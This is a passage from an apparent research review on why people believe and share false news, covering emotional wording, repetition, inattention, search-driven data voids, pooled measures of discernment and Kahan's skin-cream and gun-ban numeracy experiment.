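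Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, found much the same in the United States. They showed 998 people 16 political headlines each and asked them to pick the emoticons that matched their feelings. People reported an emotion in 69% of cases, and when they did, they were more likely to believe the headline. The increase was larger for false headlines than for true ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart. But anger was associated with better discernment on headlines that conflicted with people's politics. Research in South Korea during the pandemic found the opposite for anger, so the American result may not hold elsewhere.

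If feelings cause false belief, controlling them should help. Bago and colleagues tested this in three more experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, some participants tried to hide their feelings from an imagined observer, and others tried to read with detachment. Hiding feelings seemed to improve discernment slightly, so they repeated that condition with 3,001 people and then with 3,032. It made no difference in either experiment or in the pooled data from 6,702 people (p = 0.59).

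This is the most direct attempt to change reactions, and it found no effect. But the researchers did not check whether participants followed the instruction, and people who hide fear may still feel it.

### Instructions to rely on feeling

Martel and colleagues also ran four experiments, with 3,884 people in all, that varied how participants judged the headlines. One group read that feelings lead to good decisions and was told to rely on emotion. Another group read the same message about reason. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither message.

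Participants told to rely on emotion rated false headlines as more accurate than the control group did, with an average of 2.32 compared with 2.20 on a six-point scale. Martel and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 10%, which is correct when measured from the bottom of the scale, but the difference was 0.12 of a point, and most participants still thought the false headlines were false. Belief in true headlines did not change significantly. Discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, was about 1.21 points in the emotion group and 1.31 in the control group, and the overall test for a difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.069).

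The fourth experiment found no effect. Its 1,175 participants came from a different recruitment service, whose members resemble the American public more closely, and they followed the instructions less well than participants in the other experiments. Martel and colleagues suggest that this poorer compliance explains the null result. Alternatively, the effect may be weaker among ordinary people than among practised survey-takers. The instruction was also blunt, as the researchers acknowledge, so some participants may have answered as they thought an emotional person would.

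Telling people to use reason made no difference compared with the control group. The control group already reported relying mostly on reason, so there may have been little room for improvement. Still, the result fits poorly with the theory that people believe false news because they think too little, which implies that a reminder to think should help. It does not support Kahan's theory either, because the reason group did not become more willing to believe false headlines that suited their own politics.

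### The same claim in calm and emotional words

Most earlier research on emotional headlines compared headlines about different subjects. A headline about a poisoned child is more emotional than one about a planning committee, but it also makes a different claim. If people believe one more than the other, the cause could be the emotional wording or the event described.

Phillips and colleagues removed this confound by writing two versions of each claim. They took false claims that fact-checkers had examined and added negative emotional language to one version, keeping the core claim the same. For example, "One in twenty Hillside water tests failed this spring" might become "Disgraceful! One in twenty of our water tests FAILED this spring". Beforehand, other participants rated how each version made them feel.

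In the first experiment, 1,005 people each judged three claims, and in the second, 1,002 people each judged four. Among people who saw no fact-check, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.33 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, although the researchers had expected it to make the claims more believable. When a fact-check came with the claim, people had little belief in it whether or not the wording was emotional. The fact-check therefore reduced belief less for emotional claims, which readers already believed less.

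Those experiments included only false claims, so they could not measure discernment. To measure it, Phillips and colleagues reanalysed data from 509 people who had each judged 32 headlines, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording reduced belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so discernment improved.

Whether such wording helps readers overall depends on how much of what they see is false. Suppose that a point of misplaced belief is as bad as a point of misplaced doubt, and that a share f of headlines is false. The gain from doubting false headlines outweighs the loss from doubting true ones when:

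0.35 × f > 0.14 × (1 − f)

This holds only if more than about 29% of the news a person sees is false, and most people probably see far less false news than that. For them, emotional language would reduce belief in true news more than it would reduce belief in false news.

The effect differed widely from claim to claim, and nearly 90% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce, so some emotional versions may have lost no credibility. It is also unclear whether readers were responding to the words or to their own feelings. In the second experiment, the emotional version had provoked clearly stronger feelings in some pairs but not in others. According to the results section, emotional wording lowered belief about two-thirds less in the pairs where it had provoked stronger feelings, but the discussion section describes greater scepticism there. If the results section is right, readers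 distrust emotional words themselves, but any feelings the words produce partly offset that distrust.

Phillips and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in 58,358 Community Notes, which users of X write to correct posts and which other users rate. The estimated chance that a reader would rate a note helpful was 63% when about 7% of its language was negative, and 49% when about 60% was. Positive language was also associated with lower ratings, though the difference was smaller. Emotional notes may have been rated lower for other reasons, such as weaker evidence, and finding a correction helpful is not quite the same as believing it. Among the posts that the notes corrected, the more emotional ones received more likes and reposts.

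So emotional language may draw attention to a message while making it less credible. A reader who has just answered a question about accuracy is primed to be suspicious, whereas somebody scrolling past may not ask whether a post is true. The experiments leave other gaps:

- They used short texts, with no photographs, videos or long personal stories.
- People judged each claim once, straight after reading it. Emotional claims may be easier to remember, and a remembered claim could gain belief later.
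- The emotional versions were mostly negative, and the researchers did not separate anger from fear or sadness.

### Anger and the decision to share

Anger has a clearer effect on sharing than on belief. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments that Haoyang Jiang, Xiaozhe Peng and two colleagues ran in China. In one, 116 students rated their anger, their disgust or something neutral before saying whether they would share false headlines. Those who had focused on their anger were more willing than the others to share headlines from low-credibility sources. Disgust had no such effect, although both emotions are part of what people call outrage. On social media, misinformation draws more outrage than trustworthy news, according to Kellogg Insight's *Feeling outraged think twice before hitting share*.

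In another of the experiments, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry and then judged 36 true and false headlines. The researchers analysed the answers and response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the model, a reader starts midway between two limits, "share" and "don't share". The reader's assessment of the headline moves them steadily towards one limit, while random variation moves them back and forth, and they decide when they reach either limit.

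The distance between the limits is the decision threshold. When it is large, the reader takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. In a simple version of the model, with threshold a, a pull of strength v and random variation set to 1, the chance of ending up on the side that the evidence favours is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a × v))

Suppose a headline is dubious, so the evidence weighs against sharing it with strength v = 1. With a decision threshold of a = 2, the reader shares it anyway 12% of the time. With a = 1.2, the reader shares it 23% of the time and takes less than half as long to decide. The reader understands the headline equally well in both cases, because v has not changed.

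Jiang and colleagues found this kind of change. Anger lowered the decision threshold but did not affect people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The decision threshold is different from the acceptance threshold used to measure partisan bias. In this model, an angry reader is quicker to act but no more gullible. Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*, applied the same model to existing data on online sharing to separate how persuasive a message is from how cautious its readers are.

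The anger came from a personal memory, so it was unrelated to the headlines. But the sample was only 63 students, and they reported what they would share without posting anything.

Other emotions may work differently, and the effect of anger may depend on the person. In *Fuel for Fake News*, Chen (2025) studied anger, fear and joy in 600 American adults. Fear made people less willing to share political statements that they judged true. Anger made people who were strongly hostile to the other party more confident and more willing to share, but it had the opposite effect on people with little hostility. The finding about fear seems to conflict with *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies by Sun and Xie (2026), in which anxiety had a stronger link with sharing misinformation than any of the other four cues examined (r = 0.34). The difference may arise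 because people pass on alarming news to warn others, and fear unrelated to the news gives them no such reason to share it.

### Feeling hostile to the other side

Chen's results suggest that political anger should matter most to committed partisans. Jin Woo Kim tested this in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* by varying both the evidence and the feeling. Both experiments used messages about whether the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, raised or lowered the cost of care.

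In the first experiment, 1,514 people read strong or weak evidence for or against the law. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the evidence, even when it went against their party. Months later, they had forgotten information that suited their views and information that didn't equally.

In the second experiment, some of the 4,506 participants wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other, while others wrote about why their own party dissatisfied them. The first task widened the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 6 to 7 points out of 100. Participants then read a message about the law that was either civil or included insults. One version called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

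| Setting | Shift after congenial evidence | Shift after uncongenial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thoughts about own party, civil message | 4 points | 6 points |
| Hostile thoughts, insulting message, or both | 7 points | 3 points |

The shifts are in percentage points of support for the law, in the direction of the evidence. In the hostile settings, the same facts left Democrats and Republicans further apart. A civil message in favour of the law had no effect on Republicans who had first thought about what they disliked in the Democrats, but it moved other Republicans by 6 points. People's factual beliefs about health costs followed a similar pattern.

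Because Kim assigned the writing tasks at random, differences in knowledge or trust cannot explain the result, which is some of the best evidence that loyalty changes how people use information. Every Democrat and Republican in the second experiment did one of the two tasks, so part of the effect may come from criticism of one's own party making people unusually open-minded. However, participants in the first experiment, who did neither task, were about as open. The effect was on attitudes to a real law after people read real evidence, not on belief in false stories. It still matters for disinformation, because a campaign that stirs up hostility can make people less receptive to facts that would contradict it.

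Survey evidence on anger is consistent with the experiments. In *Angry and Wrong*, Weeks (2024) used three waves of a survey during the 2020 American election and found that partisan media, particularly conservative media, could make people angrier about politics, and that this anger was followed by less accurate beliefs. Because people choose their media, the survey cannot rule out other causes as an experiment can.

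### Which manipulations change belief

The best-supported causal finding is that emotional wording reduces belief in false claims. This effect appeared in all three experiments, although it varied from claim to claim. Telling people to rely on feeling slightly increases belief, but this effect did not appear in one of the four experiments. Nobody has shown that a reader's emotional reaction to a message causes belief, and attempts to suppress reactions showed no benefit.

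Of the four topics in this report, the evidence on mood is the least settled. The only experiment included here that changed people's general mood before they judged headlines comes from a thesis, and the correlational findings conflict. Hostility towards a political party, a narrower feeling, does affect how far evidence changes people's minds. In a small sample, anger about something unrelated affected sharing but did not make people worse at judging the truth.

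Given these results, alarming language is a poor guide to whether a claim is false. Many programmes that teach people to spot manipulation treat emotional language as a warning sign, but participants found false claims more believable when they were worded calmly. A reader who watches only for outrage would miss those calmly worded claims.

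## Experiments on repetition, inattention and uncertainty

People can find a claim more believable just because they have seen it before. If a Hillside parent scrolls past the message about the water on Monday and sees it again on Thursday, it will probably seem slightly truer the second time, even though she has learned nothing about the water in between. This is the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied for almost fifty years, mostly with trivia.

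### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. One of the false statements, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Only some statements came back in every session. People became more inclined to call these repeated statements true, whether or not they were, but their ratings of the others did not change.

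The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to understand the second time they read it, because they have already worked out what it means and how its parts fit together. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Readers notice the ease but don't realize it comes from having read the statement before, so they take it as a sign that the statement is true.

Some evidence for this account comes from research in which the effect reversed once participants had come to associate ease with falsehood (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*). Ease relative to other statements also seems to matter. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect appears reliably only when people judge easy and difficult statements together, so a familiar claim may gain the most credibility when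 it appears among unfamiliar ones.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) analysed the effect with the drift-diffusion model, which researchers also used to study anger and sharing. People read repeated items faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. Evidence for "true" also seemed to build up faster, but only when the analysis included reading time. Readers may therefore lean towards believing a repeated claim before they begin to weigh it.

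Under the referential theory, a rival to the fluency account, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a claim mentions, and a well-connected claim seems true. Paraphrasing a claim should then work as well as repeating it word for word, and Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. But the fluency account can also explain this result, because a familiar meaning is easier to grasp.

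*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* disputes that the effect is a flaw at all. It uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes people's beliefs more accurate if the source is generally truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose a newspaper is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are accidents that it is unlikely to make twice. A reader who starts at 50% should be 80% sure after one report. After a second, the figure is:

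0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%

If the newspaper is lying, it will print the same lie again, and the second report should not move the reader at all.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a repetition effect of g = 0.37 (g is a version of d). If the ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The estimate is corrected for publication bias because small studies with weak results appeared to be missing.

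The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, compared with 0.41 for trivia and similar statements. Researchers usually choose trivia that people cannot judge from what they know, whereas many headlines include something readers can check against common sense. The headline estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34.

EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Belief rose most the second time people encountered a statement, and further repetitions added only a little. Someone who pays to show the same people a claim fifty times should therefore expect far less than fifty times the effect.

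How quickly the effect fades is less clear. In the pooled data, it was 0.46 when people judged the statements immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. But Ye and colleagues found no consistent decline once they allowed for other differences between the studies. Bowes and Fazio (2026) point out in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that other research has found the effect after a month.

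People also vary around these averages. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, followed 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another through five sessions over 33 days. Repetition affected some people substantially more than others, and these differences were stable enough for the researchers to call the effect "trait-like".

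### Why knowledge gives only partial protection

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that it affects only people who do not, but in 2015 Lisa Fazio and three colleagues tested this by checking afterwards what each participant knew. People who knew that the one-eyed giant of Greek myth is a Cyclops still gave higher truth ratings to the statement that it is the Minotaur if they had read that statement before, apparently because they did not always use what they knew.

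Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In one, people search their memory first and go by ease only if the search fails. In the other, they go by ease first and search their memory only if ease does not settle the matter. Let K be the chance that a reader finds the right answer in memory, F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then:

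Knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

As a made-up example, suppose repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.4 and G is 0.5. The models make the same prediction for a reader who knows nothing about the subject (K = 0), but different predictions for one who usually knows the answer (K = 0.8).

| Reader | Calls a new false statement true | Calls a repeated false statement true | Increase |
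|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing (either model) | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Usually knows, knowledge first | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| Usually knows, ease first | 28% | 46% | 18 points |

The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, so the paper became known for showing that knowledge does not protect people. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found that the knowledge-first model Fazio and colleagues had used had more unknowns than the data could determine. A repaired version fitted seven existing datasets about as well as the ease-first model.

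The researchers then ran two new experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition affected judgements of obvious falsehoods least (d = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements), and the knowledge-first model fitted much better than its rival. In the second, 126 German students read a hint before each statement. A useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, shown before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Useful hints made people much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though this time neither model fitted well.

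So knowledge probably does take priority when people recall it. A Hillside parent who remembers, while reading, that the failed tests were about colour is better protected than one who read that last month and doesn't think of it.

### False headlines that people have seen before

Unlike trivia about Greek myths, political disinformation is often outlandish and gives half of its readers a reason to reject it. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested whether the effect extends to false political headlines. They showed 949 Americans six true and six false headlines formatted as Facebook posts and asked whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, people rated the accuracy of those 12 headlines and 12 new ones on a four-point scale.

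False headlines received an average accuracy rating of 1.77 if people had just seen them and 1.65 if they had not. Ratings rose for headlines that went against a person's politics as well as for those that suited them, and in another experiment the increase lasted a week. Half of the participants had first seen the false headlines with a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. The tag made people less willing to share the headlines, but they still seemed more accurate on the second viewing than new false headlines. Ye and colleagues similarly found that labels calling a claim false did not reliably change the effect of repetition, although telling people which statements were false after they had read them reduced it.

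Pennycook and colleagues point out that the number of people who thought the false headlines accurate almost doubled after a single viewing, from 38 to 73 out of 949. But more than nine in ten still rated the false headlines they had seen as inaccurate on average. True headlines were rated 0.96 points higher on the scale than false ones, a difference eight times as large as the effect of having seen a headline before. Repetition makes a claim slightly more believable, but most false headlines start out so implausible that the small increase isn't enough to make people believe them.

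The same reasoning may explain why a separate experiment found no effect of repetition on absurd statements. Pennycook and colleagues had 409 people judge statements such as "The earth is a perfect square". On a six-point scale, repeated ones averaged 1.13 and new ones 1.11, a difference no larger than chance would produce, while plausible but false trivia rose from 3.39 to 3.77 with repetition. Repetition could still make every claim more convincing by, say, a fifth of a standard deviation. Acceptance would then rise from 50% to 58% for a claim that half of readers believed when it was new, but only from 0.13% to 0.26% for one that almost nobody believed, a change no ordinary experiment could detect.

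Later researchers used more repetitions and a finer scale to look for the hidden change. According to Movendi International's *Repetition can make even highly implausible statements seem true*, 53% of people moved towards "true" after repetition, 19% did not move and 28% moved towards "false". On average, people still rated every kind of statement as false, but less firmly. The BPS Research Digest calls the shifts relatively small. Because the repetitions were few and close together, the results are little evidence of what months of hearing the same absurd claim would do.

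Greater belief does not necessarily change what people plan to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18), but were no less willing to get vaccinated. Repetition may have more influence on sharing, since Udry and Barber (2024) report in *The illusory truth effect* that it makes people more willing to share news headlines.

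### Whether thinking helps

The effect of repetition depends a good deal on what people do when they first see a claim. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had 575 people rate headlines for either interest or truthfulness. Later, headlines rated for interest seemed more accurate than new ones, but headlines rated for truthfulness did not. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same for advertising claims. In the pooled data, the effect of repetition was 0.10 when people had judged the claims' truth when they first saw them and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. However, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection wears off after about two days.

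These experiments change what people think about without changing how much they think. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) directly tested the effect of more thought, because Pennycook and Rand expect it to reduce belief in false news, while Kahan expects it to strengthen partisan bias.

About 600 Americans judged twice whether each of 16 political headlines was accurate. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a grid while they read. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit. About 400 others answered only once, with no time limit and no dots to remember. Comparing their answers with the first group's quick ones guards against the possibility that people change an answer only because they are asked again.

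People believed false headlines less when they had time to think, and their belief in true headlines did not fall. This held whether or not a headline suited their politics. They believed headlines that suited their politics more than those that did not, but the gap was the same in quick and considered answers (p = 0.96). People who answered once without time pressure also believed false headlines less than those who answered in a hurry. An earlier test with 623 people and non-political headlines gave the same result.

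This is good evidence against Kahan's prediction for headlines of this kind. It also fits poorly with the idea that intuition is mainly to blame, because people's quick answers were already fairly good. In the statistical model, the effect of a headline being true was about four times as large as the gain in discernment from having time to think. Thinking did not change partisan bias, so people were still more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics than false headlines that didn't.

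The quick answers may not be pure intuition, either. The seven-second limit was the average time people took to read a headline in a trial run, so slow readers may have answered before they finished reading. Bago and colleagues also acknowledge that few of the online workers they tested believed the false headlines, so the experiment may have missed the people most likely to fall for them.

When a headline went against their politics, people who had first given a hurried answer were somewhat worse at judging it afterwards than people who had answered only once. Their first answer seems to have influenced their second. Someone who posts an instant reaction to a story and reads it properly later may have the same difficulty.

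### Sharing without asking whether a claim is true

People on social media rarely judge a headline at leisure and are usually deciding whether to share it. In experiments published in 2021, Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and several colleagues showed Americans true and false political headlines. They asked half the participants whether each headline was accurate and the other half whether they would consider sharing it.

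| | True headlines compared with false | Headlines that suited the reader's politics compared with those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Called accurate | 56 points higher | 10 points higher |
| Would consider sharing | 6 points higher | 19 points higher |

One false headline reported that the authorities had arrested more than 500 members of a "migrant caravan" with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans asked about its accuracy called it accurate, but 51% of Republicans in the group asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it. At the end of the study, participants most often said that it was "extremely important" to share only accurate content.

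Gawronski and colleagues found a similar drop in discernment but no significant rise in partisan bias. The evidence that people attend less to truth when they share is therefore stronger than the evidence that they attend more to politics.

There are three obvious reasons why someone might share a false headline. They may believe it, which the researchers call confusion. They may know it is false but care more about something else, which is a matter of preference. Or they may not have considered whether it is true, and would not have shared it if they had. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared people who were asked only whether they would share each headline with people who first rated its accuracy.

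Suppose that 100 people in each group see the same false headline. In the group that answers only about sharing, 30 would share it. In the other group 15 would, of whom 10 have just called it accurate and 5 have just called it inaccurate. The calculation is:

Inattention: (30 − 15) / 30 = 50%

Confusion: 10 / 30 = 33%

Preference: 5 / 30 = 17%

These invented numbers are close to the real proportions that Pennycook and Rand give in their review. The design assumes that asking about accuracy directs attention to a belief people already have, but the experiment by Bago and colleagues suggests that the question may also change the belief. Suppose 6 of the 15 people who held back would have believed the headline at a glance, and saw that it was false only because the question made them stop and think. The calculation counts them under inattention, although a mistaken belief would have led them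 to share it. If they were counted under confusion instead, confusion would account for 16 of the 30 shares and inattention for 9.

The distinction may not matter much for a platform, since a question would stop these people from sharing in either case. Accuracy prompts, which are short reminders to consider whether content is true, are based on this idea. The distinction matters more for the theory, because a person who shares without thinking about truth has not necessarily been deceived.

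### Judging with little knowledge

Some claims are hard to judge however much attention a person gives them. A parent who has never heard of the water company's testing programme can't recall anything about it, so she may instead go by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. They asked people whether a random English word is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. K is more common in the third position, but most people chose the first, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

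Availability resembles processing fluency, but it leads people to misjudge how common something is, not whether a particular statement is true. A parent who has seen several posts about failed water tests can recall failures easily and may conclude that most tests fail. This can happen even if every post was accurate, because people rarely report tests that went well.

People also judge a story by whether it fits a pattern they already know. Haghighi and Wong (2026), in *Susceptibility to Misinformation*, asked six people to think aloud while they evaluated misleading stories about vaccines, climate change and bioweapons. Stories that matched a person's existing associations tended to confirm what they thought, while a mismatch could make them suspicious and lead them to reconsider. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the participants described their thinking as they judged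 the stories, which a rating scale doesn't record.

Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested the standard advice to look up what you don't know in five experiments, published in 2024 as *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*. People read recent news articles, some of them false, and judged whether they were true. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. In one experiment, the increase was about 19% compared with people who weren't encouraged to search.

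To find out why, the researchers used a browser extension to record people's search results. The increase was concentrated among people whose results included lower-quality sources. Journalists often ignore an obscure false story, at least for a while, so the only pages about it may be copies and sites that agree with it. Researchers call this gap in information a data void. People can end up in one by searching for a distinctive phrase from a false headline, because this mostly turns up pages that use the same phrase. A Hillside parent who searches for "Hillside water tests company hoped we'd never notice" will find the rumour, whereas "Hillside water test results" might bring up the company's report.

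Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, and the evidence was inconsistent for true stories from mainstream ones. So the harm comes from what the search finds, and these results don't show that people should stop checking. Looking up a claim that fact-checkers have already covered may well help, but the people who most need to check often hear a rumour before anyone has answered it.

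Many studies have compared people's reliance on such shortcuts with how much misinformation they share. In Sun and Xie's meta-analysis, anxiety was more strongly linked to sharing than the other four cues were.

| Cue | Correlation with sharing misinformation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's anxiety | 0.34 | 12% |
| Agreement with what the reader already thinks | 0.25 | 6% |
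| Endorsement by other people | 0.13 | 2% |
| A fact-checking label | −0.12 | 1% |
| An authoritative source | No reliable link | |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even anxiety leaves nearly nine-tenths of the differences in sharing unexplained.

The evidence is mostly correlational, so it cannot show that the cues cause the sharing. People may become anxious from passing on a lot of alarming news, and people who spend a lot of time online may see more endorsements and share more of everything. Agreement with existing views could reflect loyalty or prior knowledge. The absence of a link between authority and sharing is also weak evidence about belief, because people can find a message credible without wanting to pass it on. British WhatsApp users found false messages more credible when they carried the BBC's name.

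## What pooled data and surveys show about who accepts false claims

Most of the experiments described so far changed something about a message or its reader and measured the effect. Researchers can also pool many experiments or survey thousands of people to estimate how well people judge news on average and who judges it badly.

### How well people tell true news from false

In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay combined data from 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. The average gap was d = 1.12, which means that if ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. Among the 42,074 people whose individual ratings were available, about 80% rated true news higher on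 average, while 12% rated false news higher.

People who tell true from false fairly well can still lean towards one kind of mistake. Suppose people rate true news 0.60 and false news 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect judge would give 1 and 0, so their ratings are off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. They doubt true news a little more than they believe false news. Across the pooled studies, people leaned the same way (d = 0.32).

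This lean may matter more than its size suggests, because most news is true. If 5 of every 100 stories a person sees were false, and the person misjudged a third of each kind, they would wrongly reject about 32 true stories and believe about 2 false ones. But believing some false stories does far more harm than rejecting a true one, and people may be less suspicious at home than in a study where half of the headlines are false.

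Fourteen of the articles compared politically congenial headlines with uncongenial ones. Discernment was about the same for both (a difference of 0.08, p = 0.097), but the lean towards doubt was 0.58 for uncongenial headlines and −0.20 for congenial ones, a difference of 0.78. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, not too gullible about news they like. However, the negative score for congenial headlines is a lean towards belief, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Without politically neutral headlines for comparison, it is hard to say whether politics makes people more sceptical of one side, less sceptical of the other, or both.

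### The choice of headlines

These averages depend on which headlines researchers choose. Most studies take their false headlines from fact-checking websites and their true ones from mainstream news, which probably makes the task easier than everyday reading. In three of the articles, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and fact-checkers or the researchers themselves judged them soon afterwards. The 10,170 Americans in these studies were worse than the overall average at telling true from false, and they leaned towards belief rather than doubt. So the finding that people are too sceptical may hold only for the kind of headlines most researchers use.

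Presentation matters as well. People were more sceptical of headlines with a picture and a short summary, as on Facebook, than of plain text.

The 40 countries are unevenly represented. Europe supplied 54% of the participants, the United States 34%, Asia 6% and Africa 2%. People in every country rated true news higher than false news on average, but Americans distinguished the two somewhat better than participants from the other countries combined.

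### Age, education and party

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual answers from 31 American experiments to find out who judges news badly. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements, 68% of them correct. They were about equally good at recognising true and false headlines, so they showed no overall lean towards doubt. Part of the difference from Pfänder and Altay's result may come from the answer format, since the lean in their data was smaller in studies with yes-or-no answers than in those with a four-point scale.

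The table gives the estimates in the model's units, in which the average participant's discernment is 1.19. A negative number in the last column means a higher acceptance threshold.

| Characteristic | Discernment | Readiness to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Being older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (unclear) | +0.10 |
| Better analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
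| Woman, compared with man | +0.01 (unclear) | −0.07 |
| Congenial headline | +0.10 (unclear) | +0.29 |
| Familiar headline (six studies) | +0.16 (unclear) | +1.03 |

Older participants did better, although other research finds that older people share more false news than younger people do. The participants may know more, or they may just be more at ease online than others their age, as older people who take online surveys probably are.

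The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?* led with a finding that surprised the researchers, that educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation as others. But the model compares people with the same analytic thinking score, so its estimate for education leaves out any benefit that comes from improving analytic thinking. A small separate benefit is also possible, because the margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.13.

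Republicans' lower discernment could reflect the news they see as much as any difference in ability. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that false news more often favours conservative positions and that Republicans see more of it. Democrats and Republicans showed about the same partisan bias, meaning they were about equally inclined to believe news that suited their politics.

Familiarity had the largest estimate, but people reported for themselves which headlines were familiar. Experiments that repeat headlines find a small effect, so part of the link may come from people calling a claim familiar because they already believe it. Familiarity could also explain some of the partisan bias, since people see more news that suits their side.

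The website used to recruit participants made nearly as much difference to discernment as analytic thinking did. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 0.60 higher than people recruited through Lucid, another survey service. An estimate of how well Americans judge news may therefore describe one website's regular survey-takers rather than Americans in general.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

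People who think more analytically are better at telling true claims from false ones, but they might still be more biased, as Kahan's theory of identity protection predicts. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 1,111 Americans, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). Some participants saw the results of an imaginary skin cream trial and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse.

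| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

A smaller proportion of the cream users got better (223 of 298, or 75%) than of the people who didn't use the cream (107 of 128, or 84%). This is easy to miss because more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). Those counts are misleading because the groups differ in size. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the same numbers to explain the common error of comparing only the 223 with the 107.

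Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime data from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants in each version, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban cut crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly. The skin-cream version was hard even for people good with numbers, but 75% of the top tenth on a numeracy test got it right, compared with only 57% for the gun version. Being good with numbers helped liberal Democrats mainly when the correct answer was that the gun ban cut crime, and conservative Republicans mainly when the correct answer was that it raised crime.

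People with high numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted their side. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a wide margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

Kahan and colleagues explain this as selective effort. Suppose the table seems at first glance to show that the ban cut crime, but the proportions show that it raised crime. A Republican who opposes the ban dislikes the first answer and looks again, and one who is good with numbers finds the mistake. A Democrat who supports the ban is satisfied with the first answer and stops, even if they are good with numbers. When the results are reversed, the Democrat looks again and the Republican stops.

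Prior beliefs could also explain the pattern, if people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstruct the mechanism behind the numeracy effect and conclude that it does not involve motivated reasoning in Kahan's own sense.

### Replications of the gun experiment

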